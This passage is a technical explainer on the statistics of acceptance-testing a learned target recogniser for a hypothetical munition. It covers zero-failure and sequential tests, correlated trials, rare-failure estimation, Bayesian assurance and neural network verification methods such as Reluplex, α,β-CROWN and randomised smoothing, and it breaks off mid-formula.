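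Collins (2010), in *Binomial Distribution*, gives US Army statisticians software for these calculations. Showing 90% reliability with 95% confidence takes 29 trials without a failure or 46 with one. The report's summary accidentally swaps the two percentages, but 95% reliability with 90% confidence would take 45 trials without a failure. The same method gives a bound on the failure rate for any result. In Collins's table for 500 trials, one failure supports a failure rate of at most 0.94% with 95% confidence. With two failures, the bound rises to 1.25%, which would not meet the munition's specification.

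### Consumer's and producer's risk

Consumer's risk is the chance that a test passes a bad component, and producer's risk is the chance that it fails a good one. The 299-trial test limits consumer's risk to 5% but does not limit producer's risk. An operating characteristic curve shows both risks by plotting the chance of passing against the true failure rate. The table below gives points on the curves for three plans.

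| True failure rate | 299 trials, no failures | 473 trials, at most 1 | 773 trials, at most 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% | 99% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 76% | 93% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% | 46% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A recogniser with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the specified limit, still fails the 299-trial test 78% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a rate of about 0.035%, nearly 30 times lower than the limit. Longer tests that allow some failures pass good components more often at the same consumer's risk.

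Buyer and supplier therefore usually agree on two failure rates, one that is unacceptable and a lower one that the supplier designs for. Some quality engineers call the range between them a zone of indifference, a term Schmieder lists among definitions from an American military handbook. Narrowing this zone requires more test encounters. If the unacceptable rate is 1% and the design rate is 0.5%, limiting both the buyer's and the supplier's risk to 10% takes about 1,900 encounters, with up to 13 failures allowed.

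*Reliability Demonstration Plans*, a chapter of the British Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems (R&M stands for reliability and maintainability), illustrates the same trade-off with an artillery fuze. The minimum acceptable reliability is 70% per firing, a low figure chosen to keep the example simple. One plan is to fire nine times and accept the fuze unless there are four failures. A fuze at the 70% minimum passes this test 73% of the time, while one with about half the failure rate fails it 4.5% of the time. The supplier would probably like that plan, but the customer would not. To hold the risks of passing the worse fuze and failing the better one to about 10% each, the testers need 60 firings and reject the fuze at the fourteenth failure.

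### Sequential tests

A test with a fixed number of trials can continue long after the outcome looks obvious. In a sequential test, testers decide after every trial whether to accept, reject or continue. Most such tests use a method that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The testers keep a running ratio of the results' probability at the unacceptable rate to their probability at the design rate.

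Take an unacceptable rate of 1% and a design rate of 0.2%. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.01 / 0.002 = 5, and each success multiplies it by 0.99 / 0.998, or about 0.992. For a consumer's risk β of about 5% and a producer's risk α of about 10%, the testers accept when the ratio falls to β / (1 − α) = 0.056 and reject when it reaches (1 − β) / α = 9.5. In between, they continue. The rule works out as follows:

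| Failures so far | Accept after | Reject if they all occur within |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360 encounters | – |
| 1 | 561 encounters | – |
| 2 | 762 encounters | 122 encounters |
| 3 | 963 encounters | 323 encounters |

Under the sequential rule, a recogniser with a true failure rate of 0.2% needs about 530 encounters on average, compared with 773 for a fixed plan with similar risks. At a true failure rate of 1%, the average is about 310. The saving isn't guaranteed in any single test. A flawless recogniser needs 360 encounters, more than the 299 of the zero-failure plan, because the sequential rule can still pass a component that fails early in the test.

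A sequential test could in theory continue forever, so most plans set a maximum length. The test is likely to run longest when the true rate lies between the two agreed rates. PPI, a systems-engineering training company, reproduces advice from an American military handbook to plan for the maximum length rather than the expected stopping point, so that a long test does not overrun its budget.

Testers have long used sequential tests on simple weapon parts. The *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 2*, describes them for one-shot devices such as squibs (small explosive igniters) and explosive bolts. Testers can't apply a sequential test's stopping rule until they know which results count as failures. They know at once whether a squib fired, but when they test an image recogniser, settling the correct label of a blurred frame may take days.

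### Frames from the same flight

All these calculations assume independent trials. Fuzes nearly meet this assumption, since each one is a separate object with its own small defects. Every copy of a recogniser has the same weights, and a typical one gives the same answer each time it receives the same image, so running one image 299 times counts as a single trial. The only source of chance is the selection of encounters, and encounters on the same flight are not fully independent because they share light, weather, terrain and camera.

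Suppose a supplier presents 299 frames without an error, each showing a different truck. The frames come from 13 flights, with 23 frames from each. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two frames from the same flight, σ² the variance of a single result, and m the number of frames per flight. The variance of a flight's total is

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Independent frames would give just mσ². The correlation inflates the variance by the factor in brackets, so n frames are worth about

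n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent trials. With ρ = 0.5, this is 299 / (1 + 22 × 0.5) = 299 / 12, or about 25. A clean run of 25 trials supports a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or about 11%. The supplier's data looked like proof of a 1% failure rate, but the real support is more than ten times weaker.

More frames from the same flights would add little. As the number of frames per flight, m, grows, each flight approaches the equivalent of 1/ρ independent trials. Here that is two, so 13 flights can never count as more than 26. To reach 299 independent trials at this correlation, the supplier needs at least 150 flights.

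The effective sample size is only a rule of thumb for a zero-failure test, because the exact bound depends on how failures cluster. If no frame fails, all the results are identical and the test gives no information about ρ, so testers have to estimate it from earlier tests in which the recogniser made errors. Without such data, they can cautiously treat each flight as one trial, but thirteen flights without a failure support an upper bound no lower than 21% on the failure rate.

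### Wrong labels

Labelling errors can make a good recogniser fail. Suppose 1% of the frames labelled "civilian truck" actually show military vehicles. A perfect recogniser would classify those frames as military, and the testers would score each one as a false declaration. The recogniser would then have only a 5% chance of passing the 299-trial test.

Mislabelling civilian trucks as military is more dangerous than the reverse, because it hides failures. People are most likely to mislabel the civilian trucks that look military, and the recogniser may well misclassify the same ones. Once mislabelled, these trucks drop out of the set of civilian trucks. If the true failure rate is 1.5% and half of the failures disappear this way, the recogniser's chance of passing rises from about 1% to about 10%.

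Rechecking the labels only where the recogniser "failed" also biases the result, since it can remove failures but never add any. Testers can avoid this by having people who can't see the recogniser's answers check all the labels, or at least a random sample. *Reliability Demonstration*, another chapter of the Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems, has a related rule that hardware contracts must define what counts as a failure, and when testers may discount one, before the trial begins.

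### A different mix of encounters

The bound applies to the mix of encounters in the test. If the mix in use differs, testers can still work out how far the bound might weaken, provided that the failure rate within each condition stays the same. Let wᵢ be the share of condition i in the test, vᵢ its share in use, and pᵢ the failure rate in that condition. If k is the largest of the ratios vᵢ / wᵢ, then

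Σ vᵢpᵢ ≤ k × Σ wᵢpᵢ.

If no condition is more than k times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use can be at most k times the rate in the test, provided the failure rate within each condition stays the same. If rain at dusk made up 2% of test encounters but makes up 20% in the campaign, k is 10, and 299 trials without a failure support an upper bound of 10% on the failure rate in use instead of 1%.

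*Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues) recommends statistical tests of whether features in the training data have a similar distribution to those in the place of use. It also recommends that assessors review how developers divided the data by time and place. Both checks are useful, but the tests may miss a real difference if the sample from the place of use is small.

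An official test set may deliberately have a different mix of examples from the one expected in use. DoD's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (Manual 5000.101, 2024) requires an independent test set that contains both new kinds of examples and ones resembling the training data. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but the failure rate on such a set is not the rate to expect in use unless testers weight each kind of example by how often the weapon will meet it.

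### Repeated attempts and tuning

The 5% consumer's risk applies to one attempt by one component. DoD's manual describes developers repeating the training phase until the model reaches its required performance, which is normal practice in machine learning. If a team produces ten versions that each have a true failure rate of 1%, and each undergoes a new 299-trial test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To keep the overall risk at 5% across ten attempts, the risk for each test must be 0.5%, which requires 528 trials without a failure.

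Reusing the same images is worse, since developers who see them can tune the recogniser until it passes. Withholding the images prevents this direct tuning, but developers learn a little even from being told only that a version failed, so a withheld test set loses some of its value each time it is used on a new version.

### Averages that hide a bad subgroup

A recogniser can meet an average limit while failing often in one rare condition, and an acceptance test may not expose the problem. Suppose 2% of encounters happen in rain at dusk, and the recogniser fails in 20% of those and in no others. It will pass the 299-trial test about 30% of the time. The test will include only about six encounters in rain at dusk, and six successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 39% in that condition.

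If an army wants the 1% limit to hold in every condition, it has to test each condition separately. The munition's eight combinations of weather, light and setting would each need 299 trials without a failure, or 2,392 in total. Even a good recogniser, with a true failure rate of 0.1% in every combination, would pass all eight tests only 9% of the time, so a realistic plan would have to allow some failures and use even more trials. Planners may prefer to set strict limits for the few conditions that matter most, such as villages, and looser ones elsewhere.

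DOT&E's *Reliability Test Planning* warns against a similar kind of averaging. It recommends that evaluators with data from several test events use a statistical model that accounts for the conditions in each event, rather than pooling the data to calculate one average reliability.

### How defence handbooks set the tests

Defence engineers rarely derive a test plan from scratch. *MIL HDBK 781A*, an American military handbook from 1996, contains sequential tests, fixed-length tests and tests of every item produced. It covers air-launched and ground-launched missiles, according to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of engineering standards. One of the handbook's sequential plans, which the Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems reproduces, has nominal risks of 10% for both rejecting a good system and accepting a bad one. Its design failure rate is half the unacceptable rate. With an unacceptable rate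 of 1% for the munition, the plan would accept the recogniser after 440 encounters without a failure, reject it if three failures occurred in the first 70, and end after at most 2,060 encounters. The real risks are close to 13%, because failures come in whole numbers and the test has a maximum length.

This plan assumes a constant failure rate over time, so it is only an approximation for separate pass-or-fail trials. For those, an appendix to the US Army test procedure *TOP 1-1-030* (2008) uses the binomial distribution, as the 299-trial test does.

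The handbooks leave the acceptable level of risk to each programme. DOT&E has no default and expects planners to justify the risks they choose and include the operating characteristic curve in the test plan. According to the British manual, programmes commonly set the producer's risk at the specified reliability but the consumer's risk at half of it, which it describes as heavily biased towards the producer. For the munition, that would mean testing against a failure rate of 2% instead of 1%. A zero-failure test would then need 149 trials, and a recogniser with a failure rate of 1.5%, which breaks the specification, would pass 11% of the time.

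Data from earlier tests can shorten the final one. Bayesian methods combine this data with new results by starting from a range of plausible failure rates, called a prior. In an example from DOT&E with a consumer's risk of 10% and one failure allowed, a Bayesian test takes 2,940 miles of driving and has a producer's risk of 5%, compared with 7,780 miles and 58% for the classical test. The reduction depends entirely on whether the earlier data is relevant, and for a learned component that data may come from a version with different weights. The British manual requires the buyer and contractor to agree on the prior before testing starts. Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2023) report in *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* that their team developed Bayesian methods to combine contractor tests, simulations and operational tests for DOT&E, and that case studies on real programmes were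 still to come.

According to the Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems, a demonstration is probably not worth its cost unless it uses items of a fixed build that represent production, closely imitates typical use, and yields enough observations. A recogniser whose developers keep retraining it has no fixed build. The manual also advises project managers to decide in advance what they will do if the equipment fails, because they will face political pressure both to fix the problem and to ignore the result.

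It is unclear whether any armed force has published an acceptance test of a learned component with its number of trials, pass mark and result. The procedures in the DoD manual call for measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, and for checks on how well the test data matches the operating environment, but they set no minimum number of trials, maximum failure rate or confidence level. The procedures focus on supervised learning and exclude reinforcement learning and generative AI until test methods for those mature. The worked examples in the British and American guidance are about fuzes, howitzers and vehicles.

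## Rare failures: estimating rates too small to test directly

A test range can supply the 299 encounters that a 1% limit requires, but an army may want a much lower limit for the worst mistakes. Suppose it also requires that the hypothetical munition mistake a marked ambulance for a military vehicle in at most one encounter in a million. By the zero-failure formula, demonstrating this at 95% confidence takes about three million encounters without a failure. At ten minutes of flying per encounter, one munition would need 57 years of continuous flight, and a hundred munitions would need about seven months. If a single failure occurred, the test would not demonstrate that the munition meets the limit.

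### The limits of testing alone

Software engineers faced this problem long ago in aircraft and nuclear reactors. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a flight computer that is allowed to fail in no more than one in a billion ten-hour missions. A computer that just meets this limit has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours, so seeing one failure would take, on average, 1.14 million years with one computer on test, or 114 years with 10,000.

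Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. If an assessor starts from a prior that represents a form of complete ignorance and sees no failure in a time t₀, the chance of a further time t without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A component that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, an assessor must first observe a billion. An assessor with only 1,000 hours of testing can claim an even chance of a million only by already believing, before the test, that the component is that reliable.

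If three redundant programs vote and each fails independently on one input in a million, a wrong majority should occur about three times in 10¹² inputs. But Butler and Finelli showed that tests can't establish independence at this level. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours and coincident failures occur once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no coincident failure, yet the system would fail over 300 times as often as it would if the programs failed independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program, tested on a million inputs, failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for every version. For example, an ambulance half hidden by smoke is probably hard for any recogniser trained on similar pictures.

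Accelerated testing offers more hope for the munition than for a flight computer. Butler and Finelli give the expected wait for a failure as

RKt / P,

where P is the permitted chance of failure in a mission of length t, K is the number of inputs per unit of time and R is the time needed to test one input. With R fixed at 0.1 seconds, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years, while one that receives an input once a month needs 16 days. They doubted that real-time systems could benefit, because slow systems usually do more work per input and testers also have to check every answer.

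If we count a whole encounter as one input, the munition is a slow system. A simulator that takes a minute per encounter, running on 100 computers, would run three million encounters in three weeks. Brute-force testing is therefore feasible for a failure rate of one in a million, but for one in a billion the same computers would need 57 years. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their argument and agreed that cheap computing had eased the statistical problem. Other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test oracle can be trusted. If a bug in the scoring software hides every failure in which the ambulance is partly out of frame, three million clean runs are weak evidence of a low failure rate.

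Regulators have dealt with these limits in different ways. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper reports that civil aviation guidance declined to set numerical requirements for software errors, while British nuclear guidance did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. The paper also observes that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because commanders weigh the risk of accidents against protection from the enemy. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most critical software but notes how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

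### Importance sampling

Simulated encounters don't have to follow the mix of conditions in use. In importance sampling, testers run rare, dangerous conditions more often than they would naturally occur, then reduce the weight of each failure to compensate. If f(x) is the probability of scenario x in use and g(x) its probability in the test, a failure in x counts as

w(x) = f(x) / g(x)

failures. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs.

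Suppose heavy rain occurs in one encounter in 1,000, and the recogniser then misclassifies 1% of ambulances but makes no mistakes otherwise. Its failure rate is 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the limit. In 10,000 plain runs the testers would expect 0.1 failures, and nine times out of ten they would see none. If they raise the share of heavy rain to 10%, they get about 1,000 rainy runs and ten failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.01, so the estimate is 10 × 0.01 / 10,000, which is again one in 100,000. Its standard error is about a third of the estimate. Plain sampling would need a million runs, 100 times as many, for the same precision.

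Suppose the recogniser is also wrong half the time when low sun shines straight into the camera, and nobody knows this. Such glare occurs in one encounter in 10,000, always in dry weather, so the true failure rate is now six in 100,000. But the 10,000 runs will include, on average, only about 0.9 encounters with glare and 0.45 failures from it, so 64% of such tests will contain no glare failure. In those tests, the testers will report about one in 100,000, a sixth of the true rate, with a standard error that looks as good as before. If one glare failure occurs, it has a weight of 1.11, over a hundred times that of a rain failure, and the estimate jumps to about 12 in 100,000. The method is correct on average over many repetitions, but testers who run it once can get an estimate far from the true rate.

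They could notice the problem by looking at the dry runs separately. About 9,000 dry runs without a failure support an upper bound of only one in 3,000 on the failure rate in dry weather. The estimate of one in 100,000 therefore depends mostly on a belief that dry weather is harmless.

The weights also have to be right. If the estimate assumes heavy rain in one encounter in 1,000 but it occurs in one in 200, the true rate of rain failures is five times the estimate. Testers who fly live trials under conditions of use don't need to know how often it rains, because rain occurs as often in the trials as in use. Weather records can supply f(x) for rain, but there are no such records for an enemy's future decoys.

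Testers often don't know which conditions to favour. In the cross-entropy method, they run a first batch of tests, pick out the runs that came closest to failure, shift the sampling probabilities towards the conditions in those runs, and repeat. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, mention importance sampling and cross-entropy among the methods engineers have used to test complete automated-driving systems. They caution that statistical approaches to vehicle safety typically need validated simulation models, detailed failure data or a fully specified prior.

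A claim that a method needs fewer tests than plain sampling is easiest to check where failures are common enough for plain sampling to measure. Testers could, for example, degrade a recogniser until it fails once in 1,000 encounters, then compare the method's estimate with the one from plain sampling. Agreement would be encouraging, but it would not show that the method finds the failures of a better recogniser. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to models of joint software failure, which experiments can refute but never confirm at ultra-high reliability.

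### Subset simulation

Subset simulation reaches a rare failure through a series of more common events. It uses the safety margin m from scenario search, which is negative when the recogniser gets a frame wrong. The testers choose falling thresholds c₁ to c₅ and write the failure rate as

P(m < 0) = P(m < c₁) × P(m < c₂ | m < c₁) × … × P(m < 0 | m < c₅),

where the upright bar means "given that". If each of the six factors is 0.1, the product is one in a million, and 1,000 runs are plenty to estimate a probability of 0.1.

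The testers first run 1,000 scenarios drawn from the mix in use and set c₁ so that the 100 lowest margins fall below it. They then make small random changes to those 100 scenarios. They accept or reject each change by a rule that keeps likely scenarios common and unlikely ones rare, and they return to the previous scenario if a change lifts the margin above c₁. Once they have 900 new scenarios below c₁, they set c₂ the same way. The procedure takes 1,000 + 5 × 900 = 5,500 runs. If the runs were independent, the standard error would be about 23% of the estimate, and plain sampling would need some 18 million runs to match it. The real precision is lower because altered scenarios resemble the ones they came from.

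The method works only if the margin shrinks gradually before failure. The first 1,000 runs would probably contain no glare, and if heavy rain lowers the margin steadily, the later runs will concentrate on rain. The method would then miss glare that turns a confident right answer into a confident wrong one. Littlewood and Strigini attributed software failures to specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than to too much of some identifiable stress. A neural network may suit the method better than ordinary code does, because its scores change continuously with pixel brightness. But a small change in the scene, such as the sun clearing a ridge, can alter most of the pixels at once.

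### Bayesian assurance tests

In a Bayesian assurance test, planners choose the number of trials to limit the chance that a passing component is bad, which requires a prior. A classical acceptance test does not limit that chance.

Take the earlier example in which 90 of every 100 recognisers have a failure rate just over 1% and the other 10 have a rate of 0.1%. After n successes, the chance that a recogniser is one of the good ones is

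0.1 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.1 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.9 × 0.99ⁿ).

This reaches 95% after 569 trials, nearly twice the classical 299. If 90 of the 100 are good instead, 83 trials are enough. Both cases use the same kind of test data, so the whole difference comes from the prior.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Real assessors rarely know the mix of good and bad components so exactly. They commonly pick a mathematically convenient curve for the prior, but when a test produces few or no failures, the shape of that curve can largely determine the result. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference instead. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with them.

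In their theorem, X is the unknown failure rate. The assessor has a prior confidence θ that X is at most ε, the developers' target, and is certain that X is not below some tiny floor. The claim to test is that X is at most p, a looser limit than ε. Of all the priors that fit these beliefs, the least favourable one puts its entire weight on two values. After n trials without a failure, it gives a confidence of

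θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The proof replaces any permitted prior with one that gives the same confidence but has only three possible failure rates: one up to ε, one between ε and p, and one above p. Moving the middle rate's weight above p always lowers the confidence, which leaves two rates. Confidence is lowest when the lower rate is ε, where a good component has the smallest chance of a clean record, and the upper rate is just above p, where a bad component has the largest chance of one. With ε = 0.1%, p = 1% and θ = 90%, this is the calculation that gave 83 trials, so 83 trials are enough for the munition's original 1% requirement whatever the rest of the prior looks like.

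Zhao and colleagues applied the theorem to automated cars. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe, a classical test needs 275 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million, while one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million. These figures were derived mathematically and have not been checked by driving the miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reports that Waymo, an American developer of automated cars, had driven just over 20 million autonomous miles by 2020, well short of even the 69 million.

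After one fatality, the 90% assessor needs 3.88 billion miles to support a claim of 4.12 fatalities per billion miles, against 1.15 billion for an assessor whose prior treats all rates as equally likely. The least favourable prior now assigns a good car a fatality rate at the floor of one in 10¹⁵ miles. A car that good would hardly ever have a fatal crash, so the crash is strong evidence that the car isn't one of the good ones. This method also never supports a claim stricter than ε, however long the car drives without a fatality.

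The 90% needs justification. Littlewood and Strigini considered an assessor who initially knows nothing about a development method and then sees it succeed n times out of n. The chance of success next time is then (n + 1)/(n + 2), so reaching 90% takes eight successes in a row on comparable products. If the limit is one in a million, someone must also have established that each of those eight products met it. Zhao and colleagues put more hope in simple safety subsystems that contain no learned parts and that engineers can verify by conventional means. Even so, they say that justifying beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from automated cars remains an unsolved problem.

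In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive the lowest probability that software will run without failure for its next m uses. For the munition with a 90% prior and 83 clean encounters, their formula gives at least an 88% chance that the next 100 encounters will also be clean. The least favourable prior for this question puts the remaining 10% of its probability at a failure rate of about 0.9%, below the 1% limit. A prior that is cautious for one claim may therefore not be cautious for another. They also report earlier findings that small departures from independent trials can significantly change the results.

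Salako and Muhammad (2026) examine logs that record an error but not its type. Suppose the munition's recogniser makes one false declaration, and the assessor has stated beliefs only about its total error rate. In the least favourable case, a good recogniser's only errors are missed vehicles. A single false declaration then reduces the assessor's confidence to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. If the log records only "one error", a finite number of successes is enough to restore confidence, so omitting the error's type makes the recogniser look better. Assessors can avoid this permanent loss of confidence by justifying a minimum rate, however small, for each type of error. The paper uses illustrative targets, not data from a real vehicle, and assumes that every label is correct.

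### Reliability growth and retraining

Zhao and colleagues also studied reliability growth models, which engineers use when a program changes during testing. Engineers fix the fault behind each failure, fit a curve to the lengthening gaps between failures, and extend it to predict how the latest version will perform, although they have hardly tested that version.

Returns from testing and fixing software diminish quickly. In data from a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated mean time to failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total test time rose nearly twelvefold. Frequent faults appear early. The rare ones that remain take longer to find, and removing each one improves reliability less. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to the failure rate of a program, which fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as engineers removed six bugs.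 They extrapolated that the program would reach the level needed for one failed mission in a billion after 23 bugs were removed, but the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Growth models can be useful for more frequent events. Zhao and colleagues fitted eight of them to 528 disengagements (handovers of control to the human driver) that Waymo reported over 51 months of road testing. Waymo gave only monthly totals, so they placed the events at random within each month. They compared each model's forecasts with the disengagements that followed. Most models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic, but correcting them for their past errors brought their forecasts closer together. The best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. Such an estimate helps in planning tests but is a poor measure of safety, because a driver who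 trusts the car more may intervene less often when intervention is needed.

A growth model can't establish that the latest change was an improvement. As Littlewood and Strigini point out, a bad fix can do unlimited harm, and the curve will not show it until the next failure. Retraining makes this worse, because it may alter every weight in the recogniser. Suppose three successive versions have failure rates of 1%, 0.5% and 0.25%, so the trend predicts about 0.125% for the fourth. If retraining has instead raised the rate to 2%, the recogniser still has a 13% chance of getting through its first 100 encounters without a failure, which would leave the trend looking intact.

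Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper describes extensions of conservative Bayesian inference that use evidence from before a change to assess the new version. One assumes that the change was an improvement. Developers who have just retrained a recogniser would need separate evidence for that assumption, most directly from testing the new version.

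## How a property of a neural network is proved

Showing that no input in a given set produces a forbidden output requires a mathematical proof, because test results can't establish a universal claim. A verifier is a program that searches for such a proof by analysing the network's arithmetic.

### What a verifier proves

A verification problem consists of a network f, a set X of inputs and a condition C that f(x) must satisfy for every x in X. The most common example is a robustness property, a claim that the output stays acceptable for every input within a defined distance of a given one. In the earlier example of such a property, X contains every image that can be made by changing each pixel of a truck photograph by at most two brightness steps. For a greyscale photograph of 100 × 100 pixels, that is up to 5¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ images, a number with 6,990 digits.

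Verifiers usually search for a counterexample, an input in X whose output violates C. If the verifier shows that none exists, the property holds, but it may run out of time before reaching an answer. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it decides every property given enough time. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound.

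### Why the search grows exponentially

The proof is hard because the network replaces negative values with zero. Without this step, the whole network would collapse into a single weighted sum, and the signs of its weights would show which corner of X gives the lowest output. Engineers call a unit with this step a rectified linear unit (ReLU). It is on when it passes a positive value through and off when it outputs zero. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is a weighted sum again, so a verifier could solve each combination of states separately. But k units have up to 2ᵏ combinations. Solving all 2⁵⁰ combinations for 50 units, at a million per second, would take about 36 years.

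There is probably no fast way to verify every network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a set of test problems that encodes logic puzzles as ReLU networks. The task in each puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true (1) and false (0) satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". A unit that computes max(0, c − a − b) outputs 1 exactly when that clause is false. The network has one such unit per clause and two more per variable to detect values other than 0 and 1, so it can produce a particular output only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve all these puzzles quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

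Real problems are often easier than the worst case. When X is small, the input to most units has the same sign throughout X, so those units are stable and need no splitting. The difficulty depends on the number of unstable units, and so on the size of X as well as the size of the network. A tool called ReluSplitter makes the same property harder to prove by rewriting a network to have more unstable units while still computing the same function.

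### A proof by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ − h₂.

The task is to prove that y is at least −0.5 for every permitted input.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, works out the range of each quantity in turn. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The lowest value of h₁ minus the highest value of h₂ is −1, so the method can show only that y ≥ −1, and the proof fails. The bound is correct but loose. h₁ is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and h₂ is 1 only when x₁ is 1, so the two can't happen together. Interval arithmetic misses this because it bounds h₁ and h₂ separately.

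The next step is to split on the unstable unit. The unit h₁ is stable because x₁ + x₂ is never negative, which leaves two cases instead of four:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂, so y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.
- If x₁ < x₂, then h₂ = 0, so y = h₁, which is also at least 0.

These cases cover every input, so y ≥ 0 and the property holds with room to spare.

Splitting an input's range also works here. If x₁ lies between 0 and 0.5, h₂ is at most 0.5, so interval arithmetic gives y ≥ −0.5. If x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1, h₁ is at least 0.5 and h₂ is at most 1, which gives the same bound. Verifiers often split input ranges when a network has only a few inputs. For an image with 3,072 inputs, halving every range would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces, so verifiers split units instead.

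### Satisfiability solvers and mixed-integer programs

A satisfiability solver looks for values that meet a list of constraints. To prove the property in the example, it adds the constraint y < −0.5 to the network's equations and searches for a solution. A solution would need 2x₂ < −0.5 in the first case and h₁ < −0.5 in the second. Both are impossible, so no counterexample exists.

Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, delays splitting units into their on and off cases. It treats the input and output of a ReLU as separate variables, temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function, and corrects them one by one. It splits a unit only when repeated corrections fail. Its successor, Marabou (2019), is a broader framework for the same kind of problem. NeuralSAT, a newer tool from George Mason University, also records the combinations it has ruled out. If it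 finds that no counterexample can have unit 3 on and unit 7 off, it skips every remaining combination that contains that pair, which rules out a quarter of all combinations.

Mixed-integer programming expresses the same choice with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. For a unit with input z between l and u, where l is negative and u positive, the output h must satisfy

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u × a, h ≤ z − l × (1 − a).

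Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and setting a = 0 forces h = 0. A general-purpose optimiser searches for the lowest y. It first lets a take fractional values, which makes the problem easy but allows combinations of values that the network cannot produce. In the example, this step gives a minimum of −0.5, at x₁ = x₂ = 0 and a = 0.5, which is just enough to prove the property. If it were not enough, the optimiser would solve the cases a = 0 and a = 1 separately and find the true minimum of 0.

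Both approaches are sound and complete for ReLU networks, at least in exact arithmetic. They are slow because each step may require solving a large system of constraints.

### Bound propagation with branch and bound

Bound propagation replaces each unstable ReLU with two straight lines, one below it and one above:

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. For h₂, with l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Substituting it into y gives

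y ≥ x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5 ≥ −0.5.

This proves the property without splitting. Unlike interval arithmetic, the method tracks how h₁ and h₂ depend on the same inputs. It also needs only multiplications and additions, which a graphics processor can do for thousands of cases at once.

Bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete. For instance, it could not prove y ≥ −0.1, although that is true. Branch and bound can prove such properties by splitting an unstable unit, calculating new bounds for both branches, discarding any branch where the property holds, and splitting the rest again. In this example, one split of h₂ would be enough to prove y ≥ −0.1.

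The leading tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. The α stands for the slopes of the lower lines, which the program adjusts to get the tightest bound. The β lets it make use of earlier splits. If a branch covers only inputs for which z ≥ 0, then for any β ≥ 0,

lowest y in the branch ≥ lowest value of (y − βz) over all of X.

Where z is positive, subtracting βz can only lower y, so a lower bound on y − βz is also a lower bound on y. The program picks the β that makes this bound as high as possible. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass the problem to a mixed-integer optimiser, using the tight bounds it has computed as l and u.

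### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids the search by building a new recogniser, g, from the original one, f. For each image, g makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and f answers "civilian" for a noisy copy with probability p, which is above one half. Then g also answers "civilian" for every image within a distance of

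R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

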